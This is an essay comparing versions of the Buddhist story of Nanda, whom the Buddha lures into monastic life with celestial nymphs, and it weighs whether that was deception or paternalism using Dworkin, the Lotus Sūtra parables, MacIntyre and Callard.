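The *Dhammapada* is a collection of verses attributed to the Buddha, and its Pali commentary supplies a story for each verse or group of verses. Nanda's story is available in English as *The Story about the Elder Nanda*, Ancient Buddhist Texts' revision of Eugene Burlingame's translation. It opens with Nanda's ordination, which is gentler than in Aśvaghoṣa's version, though Nanda still does not choose it freely.

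On the day of Nanda's wedding, the Buddha comes for alms, puts his bowl in Nanda's hands and walks off. Nanda is too respectful to ask him to take it back. He expects the Buddha to reclaim it at the head of the stairs, then at the foot, then in the courtyard, so he follows him all the way to the monastery. There the Buddha asks whether he would like to become a monk. Nanda does not want to, but says yes out of reverence. In this version the Buddha does at least ask, and Nanda never refuses aloud, but a Buddha who could read minds would have known that he was unwilling.

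The 84000 translators interpret the bowl more kindly in their introduction to *The Sūtra of Nanda's Going Forth*. They say that the Buddha was teaching his brother "without words", and that Nanda failed to understand and followed him to return the bowl. The Pali commentator shows no sign of this interpretation, and in his version Nanda follows because he cannot politely do anything else.

A few days later the Buddha also has his young son, Rāhula, ordained. King Suddhodana is heartbroken and asks that monks not ordain any youth without his parents' permission, and the Buddha agrees. The commentator thus records that the Buddha's own father objected to how he recruited the family. The new rule protects parents, but it would not have helped Nanda's bride, and it doesn't require the candidate to be willing.

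In the Burmese life's retelling of the commentary on the Aṅguttara Nikāya, Nanda later tried to run away. Before he got past a thicket, he thought he saw the Buddha blocking his way, and he turned back with his mind "crumpled like a burnt feather". The episode weakens the defence that Nanda could always have left.

The Dhammapada commentator then follows the Udāna almost word for word, except that the Buddha points out a monkey in a burnt field on the way to heaven. After Nanda becomes an arahat, the monks marvel that the Buddha won him to obedience by using the nymphs as *āmisa*, which Covill translates as "bait" and Burlingame as "lure". The monks mean it as praise, and the Buddha accepts the description, adding that he also won Nanda over with the lure of the opposite sex in a previous life. This commentator seems to have been rather pleased with the trick, though Covill may be right about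 the general unease.

In the earlier life, a merchant named Kappaṭa owns a donkey that carries his pottery seven leagues a day. On a trip to the city of Takkasilā, the donkey meets a female donkey, who asks whether he has anyone to rub his feet and back. He has no one, and he begins to feel mistreated. When Kappaṭa wants to leave, the donkey refuses to move. Kappaṭa threatens him with a sixteen-inch thorn, and the donkey threatens to kick his teeth out. Then Kappaṭa notices the female and promises to bring the donkey a beautiful wife like her. The donkey is so delighted that he offers to travel fourteen leagues a day.

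After a few days the donkey asks for his wife. Kappaṭa says he will keep his word but will provide food only for the donkey. He adds that whether it is enough for two, or for the foals that will follow, is the donkey's own affair. The donkey loses his desire when he hears this. The Buddha explains that he was Kappaṭa, the donkey was Nanda, and the female donkey was the woman Nanda left behind.

Comparing Nanda with an animal isn't necessarily insulting, since the Buddha himself is the animal in many of these past-life tales, called Jātakas. This donkey also talks, bargains and makes credible threats. As soon as Kappaṭa mentions the food, the donkey weighs the drawback and changes his mind, so he could have done the same in Takkasilā if Kappaṭa had told him then. Kappaṭa kept quiet because he needed the pottery moved. The comparison is awkward because, if Nanda was like the donkey, the Buddha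 withheld the drawback from someone who could have understood it.

Kappaṭa also profits from the bargain, while the donkey gets only a longer day's work. The Buddha doesn't profit, and a defender would say that this is the whole difference between them. Still, the commentator chose a story about an owner and his livestock when he could have chosen one about a disinterested trickster, such as a parent coaxing a child to take medicine. Both stories, in the Buddha's own words, show Nanda being "won to obedience". The donkey obeys and then gives up hope, but he isn't freed from anything.

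The commentator doesn't attribute Nanda's final freedom to the lure of the nymphs alone. The verses he is explaining compare passion to rain, which gets into a badly thatched house but not a well-thatched one, and the good thatch to a trained mind. This is a simpler account of Nanda's cure than the purge, and it has no stage at which someone increases his passion.

The translation oddly changes the story by having Nanda's fellow monks despise him, feel ashamed of him and torment him. He succeeds "nevertheless", which makes their mockery an obstacle he overcame. But the passage is nearly identical to the Udāna's, where other translators, probably rightly, take the shame and disgust to be Nanda's own. Even so, the Buddha's comment in the commentary leaves out the mockery and describes Nanda as striving ever since the day he saw the nymphs.

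### The elephant, and who arranged the shaming

Another commentator gave Nanda a different past life, as a war elephant. In Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Ja 182 Saṅgāmāvacarajātaka*, the Buddha-to-be trains the elephant for a king who is besieging Benares. The defenders throw boiling mud and stones from the walls, and the frightened elephant won't go near. The trainer tells him that a hero like him is at home on the battlefield and that turning back would be disgraceful. The elephant then tears up the gate pillars and takes the city.

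The trainer appeals to the elephant's pride by telling him what he is, without promising him anything or hiding anything from him. The comparison is much more flattering than the one with the donkey, although the elephant is still risking his life in someone else's war. It also matches a different part of Nanda's story. The elephant responds to a reproach, as Nanda did when his companions mocked him, while the donkey responds to a reward, as Nanda did in heaven. Each commentator apparently chose the animal that illustrated what he thought had moved Nanda.

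In the Jātaka version, the reproach is clearly the main cause of Nanda's change. Nanda has turned yellow with longing and his veins stand out. The Buddha decides to make him an arahat, asks whether he has ever been on a pilgrimage to the Himalayas, and takes him there to see the sights, showing him the burnt monkey on the way. In heaven he makes Nanda look at the nymphs again and again until he desires them. Nanda asks how to win them, and the Buddha tells him to live as an ascetic and, at Nanda's request, pledges his word.

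Back at the monastery, the Buddha tells the senior monk Sāriputta about the pledge, then eighty leading disciples, and then all the other monks. He says that Nanda made him give his word in front of the gods. This is true, but he apparently leaves out his own part in making Nanda want the nymphs. Sāriputta then asks Nanda how he differs from a hired labourer if he stays chaste for the sake of women. The question "quenched all the fire in him". The other monks shame him too, and he sets to work and becomes an arahat.

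This settles two points that the Udāna leaves open. The Buddha himself spreads the news, and the shame ends Nanda's desire before he begins to practise. In the Burmese life the Buddha goes further and tells the monks to walk near the place where Nanda meditates and remark that "a certain monastic" is striving for nymphs under the Buddha's guarantee. They do so, but they use Nanda's name and call him a mercenary and an undignified trader.

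The later writers make the Buddha's plan more competent, since he no longer relies on gossip to cure Nanda. They also make him more open to blame, because he creates a shameful motive in Nanda, exposes it to everyone whose opinion Nanda values, and in the Burmese version supplies the first line of the taunt. Neither writer offers a medical simile for this part or seems to think it needs one.

### The northern versions and the visit to hell

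Buddhists in northern India told a version in which Nanda's cure ends differently. According to 84000's summary of *The Teaching to Nanda on Entry into the Womb*, Nanda is on his way to heaven when he sees a blind female monkey clinging to a tree. The Buddha asks him to compare her with his wife, and later his wife with the nymphs. He promises that Nanda will meet the nymphs if he stays in the order. Nanda practises hard, and the other monks scorn him for his motive. He is still attached to sensual desire, so the Buddha takes him to the hells and shows him what will follow his stay with the nymphs.

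The best-known form of this scene is in the *Za baozang jing*, a Chinese collection of Buddhist tales. Nanda sees people boiling in cauldrons and notices one cauldron boiling with nobody in it. When he asks why, the attendant replies that it is for the Buddha's brother Nanda, who will be born in heaven because he became a monk and will fall into this hell when his time in heaven ends. Terrified, Nanda begs the Buddha to take him home.

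Contempt is enough in the Pali versions but fails in the northern one. Nanda learns from the mockery only what other people think of his bargain, and a man who wants something badly can put up with that. In hell, he learns that the bargain itself will lead him there. Ānanda gives him a similar warning in Aśvaghoṣa's poem, but in that version hell is only one possible result of falling from heaven.

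This makes the Buddha more honest than he is in the Udāna, because he eventually shows Nanda the full consequences of the offer himself. It doesn't excuse the delay, since Nanda accepted after seeing only half of what the offer involved, and the Buddha already knew the rest. The cauldron is also meant to frighten Nanda, and a frightened man may accept whatever gets him out of danger. Still, his fear is a better guide than his hope, which led to heaven and then to another birth. Fearing what comes after heaven gives him a reason to end rebirth altogether.

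Covill also lists a Chinese life of the Buddha and a much later Sanskrit poem by Kṣemendra among the works that tell all or part of the tale of the nymphs. But *The Sūtra of Nanda's Going Forth* leaves the nymphs out. In 84000's translation, the Buddha visits Nanda and asks, "Nanda, why do you not go forth?" Nanda asks what the words mean. The Buddha answers with a long list in verse, and Nanda proposes to remain a layman and make generous donations instead.

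The Buddha says that no donation compares with the intention to become a monk. He says that being born human is about as unlikely as a blind turtle putting its head through a yoke adrift on the ocean, or a tossed mustard seed passing through the eye of an upright needle. Nanda is convinced and becomes a monk. He has heard the proposal, made a counter-offer and received an answer, which is a fuller discussion than he gets in any version with nymphs. The Buddha still mentions rewards. Among other things, he calls going forth as a monk the wish-fulfilling gem of all happiness and says that it fills the realm of the gods.

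Mahidol University's *The Buddha takes Nanda to admire the celestial nymphs* (2002), a modern Thai retelling, describes Nanda as "coerced" into becoming a monk. It interprets the trip to heaven as a lesson that beauty has no upper limit, and that people find something supremely beautiful only because they have not yet seen anything better. Nanda grasps this, grows weary of love and beauty, and becomes an arahat without anyone mocking him. The lesson is sensible and resembles Uṇṇābha's worry about desires that replace one another for ever. But it fits poorly with the retelling's own heading, in which Nanda wants to marry one of the nymphs and the Buddha guarantees that he will get his wish if he practises. The story itself omits this bargain and goes straight from the nymphs to Nanda's disillusionment.

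### The versions compared

| Version | How Nanda becomes a monk | Who draws the comparison | What ends his desire for the nymphs | Defence of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Udāna | Already a monk when the story starts | The Buddha asks about the nymphs; Nanda brings up a monkey | Solitary practice, after mockery | None |
| *Saundarananda* | Refuses, then submits | The Buddha asks about the monkey and the nymphs | Ānanda's warning that heaven ends | Soda ash; a healer who aggravates a fault |
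| Dhammapada commentary | Says yes out of reverence, against his wishes | The Buddha shows him the monkey; Nanda makes the comparison | Solitary practice, after mockery | Bait; the donkey |
| Jātaka 182 | The Buddha receives him on a visit home | The Buddha shows him the monkey; Nanda makes the comparison | Rebukes, after the Buddha spreads the news | The war elephant |
| Burmese life of the Buddha | The Buddha admits him; he later tries to run away | The Buddha shows him the monkey; Nanda makes the comparison | Taunts that the Buddha arranged, then practice | The purge; the usual order of a sermon |
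| *Entry into the Womb* | Becomes a monk but misses his wife | The Buddha asks about the monkey and the nymphs | Seeing the hells | The full consequences, shown afterwards |
| *Nanda's Going Forth* | Persuaded by argument | Nobody | There are no nymphs | None needed |
| Thai retelling | "Coerced" | The Buddha asks about the nymphs; Nanda brings up the monkey | Seeing that beauty has no limit | A lesson about beauty |

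In every version with nymphs except the Thai one, Nanda's companions have to shame him or Ānanda has to reason with him after he sees them. In *Entry into the Womb*, the shaming is not enough, and the Buddha has to intervene again. The Thai retelling can omit this step only because it treats the sight of the nymphs as the lesson that cures Nanda of wanting them.

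## Was it deception, and was it paternalism?

In MN 58, an early discourse from the canon's middle-length collection, the Buddha sets out what he will and will not say, and he leaves no place for a helpful falsehood. Thanissaro Bhikkhu translates it as *To Prince Abhaya*. The leader of a rival sect has sent Prince Abhaya to ask whether the Buddha would ever say things that people find disagreeable. If the Buddha says yes, the prince will ask how he differs from anybody else. If he says no, the prince will ask why he upset Devadatta by declaring him doomed to hell.

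The prince has his baby son on his lap, and the Buddha asks what he would do if the boy put a stick or a piece of gravel in his mouth. The prince answers that he would take it out even if he drew blood. The Buddha then classifies statements by whether they are true, beneficial and agreeable. He never says anything unbeneficial, whether or not it is true or agreeable. He says what is true and beneficial at the proper time, even if it is disagreeable.

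That accounts for six of the eight possible combinations. The missing two are statements that are untrue but beneficial, whether welcome or unwelcome. Thanissaro remarks that the Buddha does not even consider this possibility. The Buddha may have thought that falsehoods never help anyone towards liberation, or he may have left the case open. The first is more likely, given how Buddhists generally regarded lying. Nance, in *Tall tales, tathāgatas, and truth*, describes the standard view that buddhas do not lie and that people who do can expect bad breath, birth without a tongue, and rebirth in hell.

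The guarantee was welcome to Nanda and, in the end, beneficial. Under the rule in MN 58, the Buddha could give it only if it was also true.

The same rule gives him some freedom to keep quiet. The teaching that heaven comes to an end is true, beneficial and disagreeable, so the Buddha may wait for the proper time to mention it. But the obvious time was before Nanda committed himself to winning the nymphs, and in the Udāna the Buddha never mentions it.

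### Whether the guarantee was true

The Buddha's guarantee was conditional. Nanda states the condition in Ireland's translation of the Udāna, while the Buddha states it in Aśvaghoṣa's poem. To an ancient Buddhist audience, Nanda would probably have got the nymphs if he had remained an adequate monk and died still hoping for them.

Cross takes a different view in his introduction to canto 10, *A Vision of Heaven*, calling the visit "a convenient fiction" and Nanda's goal illusory. The Buddha of these texts believes in heaven, so he is not lying about it, though a modern reader may well agree with Cross.

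Nanda kept to the holy life better than almost anyone, yet he received no nymphs. Taken as a prediction, "if you keep to the holy life, you will obtain them" was therefore false. An arahat is not reborn, so the prediction could hold only for a monk who practised well enough to be reborn in heaven but not well enough to become free.

The guarantee is easier to defend as a promise. A man who promises to drive a friend to the harbour has not broken his word if the friend cancels the voyage, and the Buddha says much the same when he tells Nanda that the promise had already lapsed. Still, a promise can be insincere without being broken if the person making it is sure he will never have to keep it.

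Whether the promise was deceptive depends on what the Buddha expected when he made it. In the Udāna he apparently learns of Nanda's freedom only afterwards, which suggests that he had not known the outcome, or at least its timing, when he made the promise. In the Jātaka commentary he decides to make Nanda an arahat before they set out, and then promises him nymphs, intending that Nanda will never have them. By giving the Buddha more foresight, the commentator makes the promise less honest, apparently without noticing.

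### Lying, misleading and not telling

Gerald Dworkin separates these charges in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. A liar asserts something he does not believe, intending his listener to believe it or at least to think the liar believes it. A speaker can also deceive by saying something true, knowing the listener will infer something false from it. And a person can deceive without asserting anything, as when a husband swaps sleeping pills for cough medicine so that his wife cannot harm herself.

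In the Udāna and the poem, the Buddha probably does not lie. He believes that this kind of practice leads to heaven, and he is willing to keep his promise.

The Buddha also withholds the fact that completed practice would end Nanda's wish for the nymphs. The charge of concealment is weaker than it seems, because the end of craving was the announced aim of the training. Ānanda explained this aim even to a visitor, Uṇṇābha, so Nanda, as a monk, could be expected to know it. He could have worked out that the holy life was likely to end his desire for women, but not that the Buddha was counting on this, if he was.

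The case that the Buddha misled Nanda is strongest in the poem, where Nanda believes that heaven lasts for ever. The Buddha, who can read his mind, speaks of ageless women and a guaranteed reward without correcting him. Each statement is true by Buddhist standards, but together they leave Nanda with a false belief, and he acts on it. This fits Dworkin's description of deception without lying.

The story of Kisā Gotamī, which Cheung (2015) discusses in *Ethical Implications of Upāya-Kauśalya*, shows a milder form of the same thing. Kisā Gotamī carries her dead child about, asking for medicine, and the Buddha tells her to bring him a mustard seed from any house where nobody has died. An instruction cannot be false, so he tells no lie, but Cheung thinks he clearly means her to believe that such a house might exist. She goes from door to door, finds that every family has lost someone, and accepts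 her child's death.

Kisā Gotamī had asked for help, and her errand would show her that her hope was false, probably within a day. Nanda had not asked for anything when the Buddha took him to heaven. Staying celibate would not have taught him that heaven ends, so he could have done it for fifty years and died still believing otherwise.

Dworkin offers a further test while discussing nudges, which steer people by changing how choices are presented without removing any option. He suggests that hidden influence limits a person's autonomy if the person would reject it on learning of it and it would then stop working. He cites a 2014 experiment by Lowenstein and colleagues on end-of-life care, in which a default option kept its effect even when people knew that someone had chosen it for that effect. The Buddha's method, by contrast, would probably have stopped working if he had disclosed it. If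 he had explained at the monastery that he wanted to show Nanda some women who would make him forget his wife, and that he hoped Nanda would later lose interest in them too, Nanda would have had every reason to refuse to go.

The Buddha could have meant well and still deceived Nanda. A kind motive may excuse misleading someone, as well as explain it, but that person still ends up with a false belief that the speaker meant him to have. Buddhists do judge actions largely by intention, and the Buddha appeals to his own in a discourse set at Naḷakapāna, where he says that he announces the rebirths of dead disciples to inspire the living and is not scheming to deceive people. *At Naḷakapāna*, an essay from the Secular Buddhist Association, considers the possibility that he made up happy stories for this purpose, and fairly calls the defence sophistry if that is what he meant.

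### The burning house

Later Buddhists addressed the question directly in the *Lotus Sūtra*, a scripture of the Mahāyāna, the movement whose followers aim to become buddhas instead of arahats. Federman (2009), in *Literal Means and Hidden Meanings*, dates it to between the first century BCE and the first century CE. In its best-known parable, a rich man's house catches fire while his children are inside, absorbed in their games. He considers carrying them out by force or explaining the danger, but concludes that neither would work. So he tells them that goat carts, deer carts and ox carts are waiting outside. They run out, and he gives each of them a magnificent carriage drawn by white oxen.

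The Buddha, who is telling the story, then asks his disciple Śāriputra whether the father lied. Śāriputra answers that the father "did not commit a falsehood," in the translation Federman uses, and would not have lied even if he had given the children nothing, because he saved their lives.

By Dworkin's definition, the father lied. He described carts that he had no reason to think were there, and he meant the children to believe him. In *Paternalism in the Lotus Sūtra*, Keown (1998) distinguishes the father's intention, which is to lie, from his motive, which is good. Federman finds this distinction helpful. Śāriputra's argument is an excellent excuse for the lie, but he presents it as a denial that the father lied.

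Cheung thinks the father has a stronger defence because he delivers the carts. This is reasonable, but Śāriputra doesn't rely on the carts to clear him. In another of the sūtra's parables, a physician's children have swallowed poison and some refuse the antidote, so he leaves home and sends a messenger to tell them that he is dead. Shocked, they take the medicine. The physician does nothing to make the message true, yet he too is cleared in the sūtra, evidently because of his motive and the result.

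The Buddha's treatment of Nanda would easily meet that standard. But the cases differ in ways that matter to anyone who thinks a good motive and a good result aren't enough.

| | The burning house | Nanda and the nymphs |
|---|---|---|
| The person misled | Young children | A grown man |
| The danger | Fire, within minutes | Further rebirths, over many lifetimes |
| The lure | Toys outside the house | Pleasures of the kind he is to give up |
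| The promise | The father gives something better | Nanda gives it back |
| Afterwards | The trick comes out and is justified | The Buddha never explains it to Nanda |

The father is excused mainly because he has no time to teach small children about fire before the roof falls in. The Buddha could have talked with Nanda for months, and if Nanda had gone home he could have come back. A defender would answer that human birth is rare and life is short, and in the poem the Buddha does compare Nanda to a man going to sleep in a burning house. But by that reasoning everyone is always in an emergency, so the emergency cannot excuse much.

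The lure also differs from the one in the parable. The burning house stands for the whole round of rebirth, including heaven, so the Buddha is tempting Nanda with a toy that is inside the house. This works only because Nanda gives up heaven before he reaches it.

The comparison between Nanda and the children is stronger when it comes to the outcome. The children expected small carts and received splendid ones, while Nanda expected nymphs and received a freedom he came to prefer. But the children could see at once that their new carts were better, because they judged them by the same taste in toys that had drawn them outside, whereas Nanda could rank freedom above nymphs only after his tastes had changed.

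### Whether the idea is as old as Nanda's story

The *Lotus Sūtra* clears the father in support of its own teaching that becoming an arahat, the goal of the older discourses, was only a lure on the way to buddhahood. In another of its parables, a guide conjures up a phantom city, which represents the older goal, so that weary travellers can rest before the last stage of their journey. On this reading, Nanda exchanged one lure for another and still had further to go.

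Federman argues that this was a new idea. In the Pali canon, he writes, the Buddha adapts his teaching to his listeners but means what he says. Nobody there recognises a gap between the Buddha's words and a hidden purpose, or supposes that he set people one goal to lead them to a contradictory one. Federman is arguing against Michael Pye, whose 1978 book on skilful means traced the idea back to early Buddhism. Pye relied on passages such as the parable of the raft, in which the Buddha compares his teaching to a raft that a traveller leaves behind after crossing a river. Federman replies that the parable is only a warning against clinging to the teaching, and that the man who built the raft was never misled about what it was for.

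Federman is right about the raft, but Nanda's story looks like the exception he says the canon lacks. The Buddha offers Nanda nymphs, and Nanda ends up unable to want them. Federman also counts only one place in the canon's discourses and verses, a verse about a boatman, where the Pali term for skilful means refers to the Buddha's teaching. He seems to have missed the Theragāthā verses in which Nanda credits a Buddha "skilled in strategies" with helping him.

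Federman could answer that neither text contains a hidden purpose. Nanda's verses don't identify the strategies, and in the Udāna the Buddha never says or thinks that he is offering the nymphs for some other purpose. If Federman is right, the Buddha of the Udāna meant his guarantee sincerely, and the evidence for deception comes mostly from later writers. Anālayo's suggestion that the story is an early sign of a changing conception of skill in means fits this evidence, since a hidden purpose is easy to read into the Udāna and the commentators later stated it outright.

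### Who may use such means

Some Mahāyāna authors saw the danger of letting everyone deceive people for a good cause. The *Upāyakauśalya Sūtra*, whose title means "skill in means", contains stories in which a bodhisattva, someone on the way to becoming a buddha, breaks a moral rule to help others. At the end the Buddha orders his listeners to keep the teaching secret from "inferior sentient beings whose store of merit is small", in Mark Tatz's translation, which Cheung quotes. Only a great bodhisattva is fit to receive it or train in it.

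The older translation by Garma Chang and colleagues is harsher: in it, the Buddha says that not a single ordinary person can accept or practise such skill. Keown used this translation and concluded that readers should interpret the bodhisattvas' actions, not simply imitate them. Peggy Morgan similarly pointed out that skilful means belong to the seventh stage of the bodhisattva's path, after a person has perfected ethics and insight. Cheung wonders whether Keown's view might have been softened by Tatz's wording, in which ordinary people are untrained and have no need of such skill. But the restriction is much the same in both translations.

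Reeves (1998), in *Appropriate Means as an Ethical Doctrine in the Lotus Sūtra*, thinks ordinary people should follow these examples. He objects to the common translation "expedient means" because what is expedient usually benefits the person doing it. He says he knows of no sūtra in which anyone gives up a principle for selfish gain and calls it skilful means. He thinks the doctrine requires people to do what will actually help someone else, which no fixed teaching can specify in advance.

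Cheung sides with Reeves but adds that a helper has to know both what would help and what the other person is like. He illustrates the first with Ernesto Sirolli, who worked for an Italian organisation that taught Zambians to grow tomatoes in their fertile valley. Hippos ate the crop overnight. The local people had known why nobody farmed there, and Sirolli later made it a rule to go only where someone had invited him.

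The Buddha satisfies both of Cheung's conditions by definition and also meets the sūtra's restriction. Hardly anyone else could repeat what he did with Nanda under these conditions. A helper would have to know that the larger desire would not take over, and that the man would respond to shame by practising harder instead of leaving in disgust.

### Three episodes, three answers on paternalism

Dworkin gives three conditions for paternalism: interference with someone's liberty or autonomy, no consent, and no motive except that person's good. He acknowledges that each condition has hard cases. The conditions apply differently to Nanda's ordination, his visit to heaven and the practice that follows, so each needs to be considered separately.

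In Aśvaghoṣa's poem, the ordination meets all three conditions for paternalism. The Buddha overrides a plain refusal, and he does it for Nanda's good, though perhaps not only for that, since he later sends Nanda out to free other people and may have had them in mind from the start. There is no paternalism in the sūtra without nymphs, where argument convinces Nanda. In the Udāna, Nanda is already a monk, so the question does not come up.

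The visit to heaven is harder to classify. Showing a man something beautiful and making him an offer does not normally interfere with his liberty, and Nanda could still have gone home afterwards. But Dworkin counts withholding information from someone who has a right to it as a clear case of interference. Nanda was about to commit his life on the Buddha's word, and in the poem he had just begged the Buddha for an antidote. That seems enough to give him a right to know that life in heaven ends. The visit in the poem is therefore paternalistic, though the one in the Udāna may be only very one-sided advice.

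Nobody interferes with Nanda once he goes off to practise alone, and in the poem he has by then also given back the guarantee and asked for the teaching. The treatment is paternalistic again in the versions where the Buddha arranges the shaming. In the retelling translated in Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Ven. Nanda's Story*, the Buddha tells the monks to call Nanda a "big servant who wants something for his service". The author compares the whole treatment to removing an old nail from a post by striking it with a smaller one until it works loose. The comparison leaves out what makes the treatment questionable, which is that it overrides Nanda's wishes.

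Sundarī does not fit the scheme, because the Buddha restricts her as well as Nanda, but only for Nanda's sake. Dworkin calls it "impure" paternalism when someone restricts a wider group than the one he is protecting, as when a government protects smokers by stopping manufacturers from making cigarettes. Sundarī's losses need a separate justification, because she had no reason to accept Nanda's good as sufficient.

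### Was Nanda impaired, or did he value something else?

Even if the Buddha acted paternalistically, he may have been right to do so. Dworkin illustrates one limited defence with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, a bystander may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. Soft paternalists allow interference only to make sure a person is acting voluntarily and knowingly, while hard paternalists would sometimes stop the man even if he knows the bridge is damaged.

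Soft paternalism would have allowed the Buddha to delay Nanda and preach to him, but not to go on once Nanda had heard the sermons and still wanted to leave. The visit to heaven is even harder to defend as soft paternalism, because Nanda returned with a false belief he had not held before. Ānanda is the soft paternalist in the poem, since he tells Nanda the missing fact and lets him decide.

A defender of the Buddha can reply that passion made Nanda's choices less than voluntary. His quick change of heart among the nymphs is some evidence for this, though he had argued coherently for going home. The defender would also need a sign of impairment other than the wish to go home, because if loving his wife more than liberation counts as proof, "impaired" only means that Nanda disagrees with the Buddha.

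In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) asks whether a person is mistaken by a standard within their own outlook, including that of their ideal self, or only by a standard wholly outside it. Nanda was wrong about the nymphs by his own standards, because he thought the pleasure would last for ever. He had made no such mistake about Sundarī, whom he wanted even though he knew that people grow old and die.

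The Buddha therefore replaced a wish that Nanda's own outlook supported with one based on a factual error. Ānanda corrected the error openly and fairly. The only paternalism that still needs defending is the Buddha's replacement of one wish with the other, which made that correction possible.

One defence of that exchange does not rest on happiness alone. Dworkin notes that some philosophers permit restricting a person's autonomy now to protect more of it later, as Mill did in refusing to let people sell themselves into slavery. Buddhists could say that Nanda was already a slave to craving, and that only an arahat is free of all compulsion. This argument has some force for a man who trembles at the sight of nymphs, but less for a husband whose wants suited his life, unless one already accepts that any attachment is a kind of slavery.

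### Keown and Goodman

Keown objects that the *Lotus Sūtra* lets doing good outweigh respect for autonomy. He borrows these terms from medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress treat both as principles that a doctor must balance, along with avoiding harm and acting justly. Buddhist writers often present the Buddha as a physician or a wise father. Keown suggests that this encourages paternalism, especially when they extend skilful means from teaching methods to moral rules. The defences of the Buddha's treatment of Nanda, which use comparisons with a nurse and with doctors, appear to be a good example.

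Goodman (2011), in *Paternalist Deception in the Lotus Sūtra*, is more sympathetic. Cheung lists him among the scholars who interpret Buddhist ethics as a form of consequentialism, the view that an action's results decide whether it is right. Goodman observes that the sūtra's parables involve weak paternalism, which means deceiving or coercing people who are not fully rational, such as small children. But the teachings that the parables defend were for normal adults, and deceiving normal adults would count as strong paternalism today. Goodman explains the mismatch by saying that Mahāyāna Buddhists thought ordinary adults so irrational that they were relevantly like the insane, so for them deceiving an adult like Nanda was close to deceiving a child in a fire.

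Dworkin distinguishes weak from strong paternalism differently, which changes the result for Nanda. A weak paternalist interferes only with a person's means, as when he makes someone who wants to be safe wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist interferes with a person's ends because he believes those ends are mistaken. On this definition, the Buddha was a strong paternalist even if Nanda was irrational, because he set out to change what Nanda wanted.

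Goodman contrasts the Buddhist view with Immanuel Kant's, which forbids paternalism because people have a duty to regard one another as rational. He argues that recent psychology supports the Buddhists. But this evidence supports the sūtra less than it may seem. Psychologists have shown that people choose inconsistently, follow habits and misjudge what will serve their purposes, but not that wanting to live with one's wife is a delusion. That conclusion depends on the Buddhist account of craving, which experiments on how people choose snacks or pensions cannot establish.

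Goodman does not think his argument allows governments to deceive people, because politicians are not qualified to use such power. He says some spiritual teachers may be allowed to deceive their students for the students' benefit. But a student must first decide which teachers are qualified, using the same judgment that Goodman's Buddhists consider close to madness.

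## Can a borrowed motive lead to a better one?

Nanda stays celibate to win the nymphs and ends up valuing the freedom that makes him stop wanting them. Any defence of the Buddha assumes that a borrowed motive can lead to a better one in this way. Parents and teachers assume the same when they reward a child for practising the piano. Philosophers have tried to explain how this change could happen, and psychologists have tested parts of it.

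### The child who plays chess for candy

In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an extract from his book *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn but badly wants candy. He offers the child fifty cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another fifty cents' worth for winning, and promises to play so that winning is difficult but possible. Motivated by the candy, the child plays to win.

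As long as candy is the child's only reason to play chess, he has every reason to cheat if cheating will work. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually find new reasons in the analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess demands. Once he does, cheating would deprive him of what he plays for.

MacIntyre calls candy a good external to chess, along with the prestige and money that adult players can win. People can always get such goods in some other way. The internal goods of chess come only from playing chess or a game very like it, and only someone with experience of playing can recognise them. He uses "practice" to mean a complex cooperative activity that has internal goods and its own standards of excellence. Farming is a practice, but planting turnips is not.

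The holy life would probably count as a practice in MacIntyre's sense, since monks train together by shared standards. In Aśvaghoṣa's poem, the relief and joy that Nanda finds in meditation are plausible internal goods. Nanda starts out much like the child, and Ānanda's complaint that Nanda treats the practice as merchandise is close to MacIntyre's point about candy.

The child can cheat by moving a piece while the adult looks away, but in the poem heaven is the natural result of good conduct, so Nanda would lose his nymphs even if no one saw his lapse. He therefore has a reason to keep the rules when he is alone, but no reason to do more than that, such as looking closely at his own desire.

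A bigger difference is that Nanda must stop wanting his reward, the nymphs, to reach the goal of the holy life. A grown chess player can love the game and still eat candy. A closer parallel would be a child who learns to do without sweets because someone has promised him a roomful of them.

MacIntyre claims that people without experience of a practice are incompetent to judge its internal goods. This helps the Buddha at first, because it gives little weight to Nanda's low opinion of monastic life. But MacIntyre also counts making and sustaining a family as a practice, so by the same rule someone who has never been married can't judge what Nanda would lose. The Buddha has been a husband and father and can claim to know both lives, but many of the teachers who might imitate him can't.

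MacIntyre also thinks that beginners must accept the authority of a practice's standards and admit how poorly they measure up. A new listener who won't admit that he judges music badly will never learn to appreciate Bartók's last quartets. In heaven, Nanda accepts the Buddha's authority only about how to obtain nymphs. He doesn't yet accept that the training could show him anything wrong with wanting them.

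The adult in the example does keep quiet about his hope that the child will come to love chess. He could safely reveal it, since the child would probably just ask for the candy, but the Buddha's method would probably have failed if he had revealed his aim.

### Callard's music student

MacIntyre hopes that the better reasons will come, but the child in his example does nothing to bring them about. The philosopher Agnes Callard is interested in people who work at acquiring a value. In an interview with Tyler Cowen, excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), she asks how people get themselves to care about things they don't yet care about.

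Her example, from her book *Aspiration* (2018), is a student who takes a music appreciation class. The student can't give the value of classical music as her full reason, because she doesn't yet see much value in it. Another reason, such as getting a good grade, would explain why she attends the class but not why she is trying to love music.

Callard's solution is what she calls a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value the person has not yet grasped. In the abstract of her earlier chapter *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she describes someone who knows that she appreciates a value imperfectly and feels the need to improve. This person's reason has two sides, something she can already appreciate and the value she hopes to understand later. She might promise herself chocolate for listening to a whole symphony without falling asleep, but she knows that the chocolate is a crutch.

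Callard compares her with a classmate who wants only the grade and would happily get it any way he could, even if he learned nothing about music. The good student wants a good grade too, but she would reject a way of getting it that left her as indifferent to music as before.

By this test, Nanda in heaven is like the classmate, because he would accept the nymphs at once if the Buddha offered them without the holy life. In the poem he knows he is unfit for liberation, but he had used this as a reason to go home, roughly like a student who decides she has no ear for music and drops the class.

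Nanda fits Callard's account much better after Ānanda speaks to him, when he gives back the guarantee and asks for a teaching whose value he cannot yet see for himself. The Buddha compares him to a man digging for water who trusts that it is there before he sees any, which describes a proleptic reason rather well.

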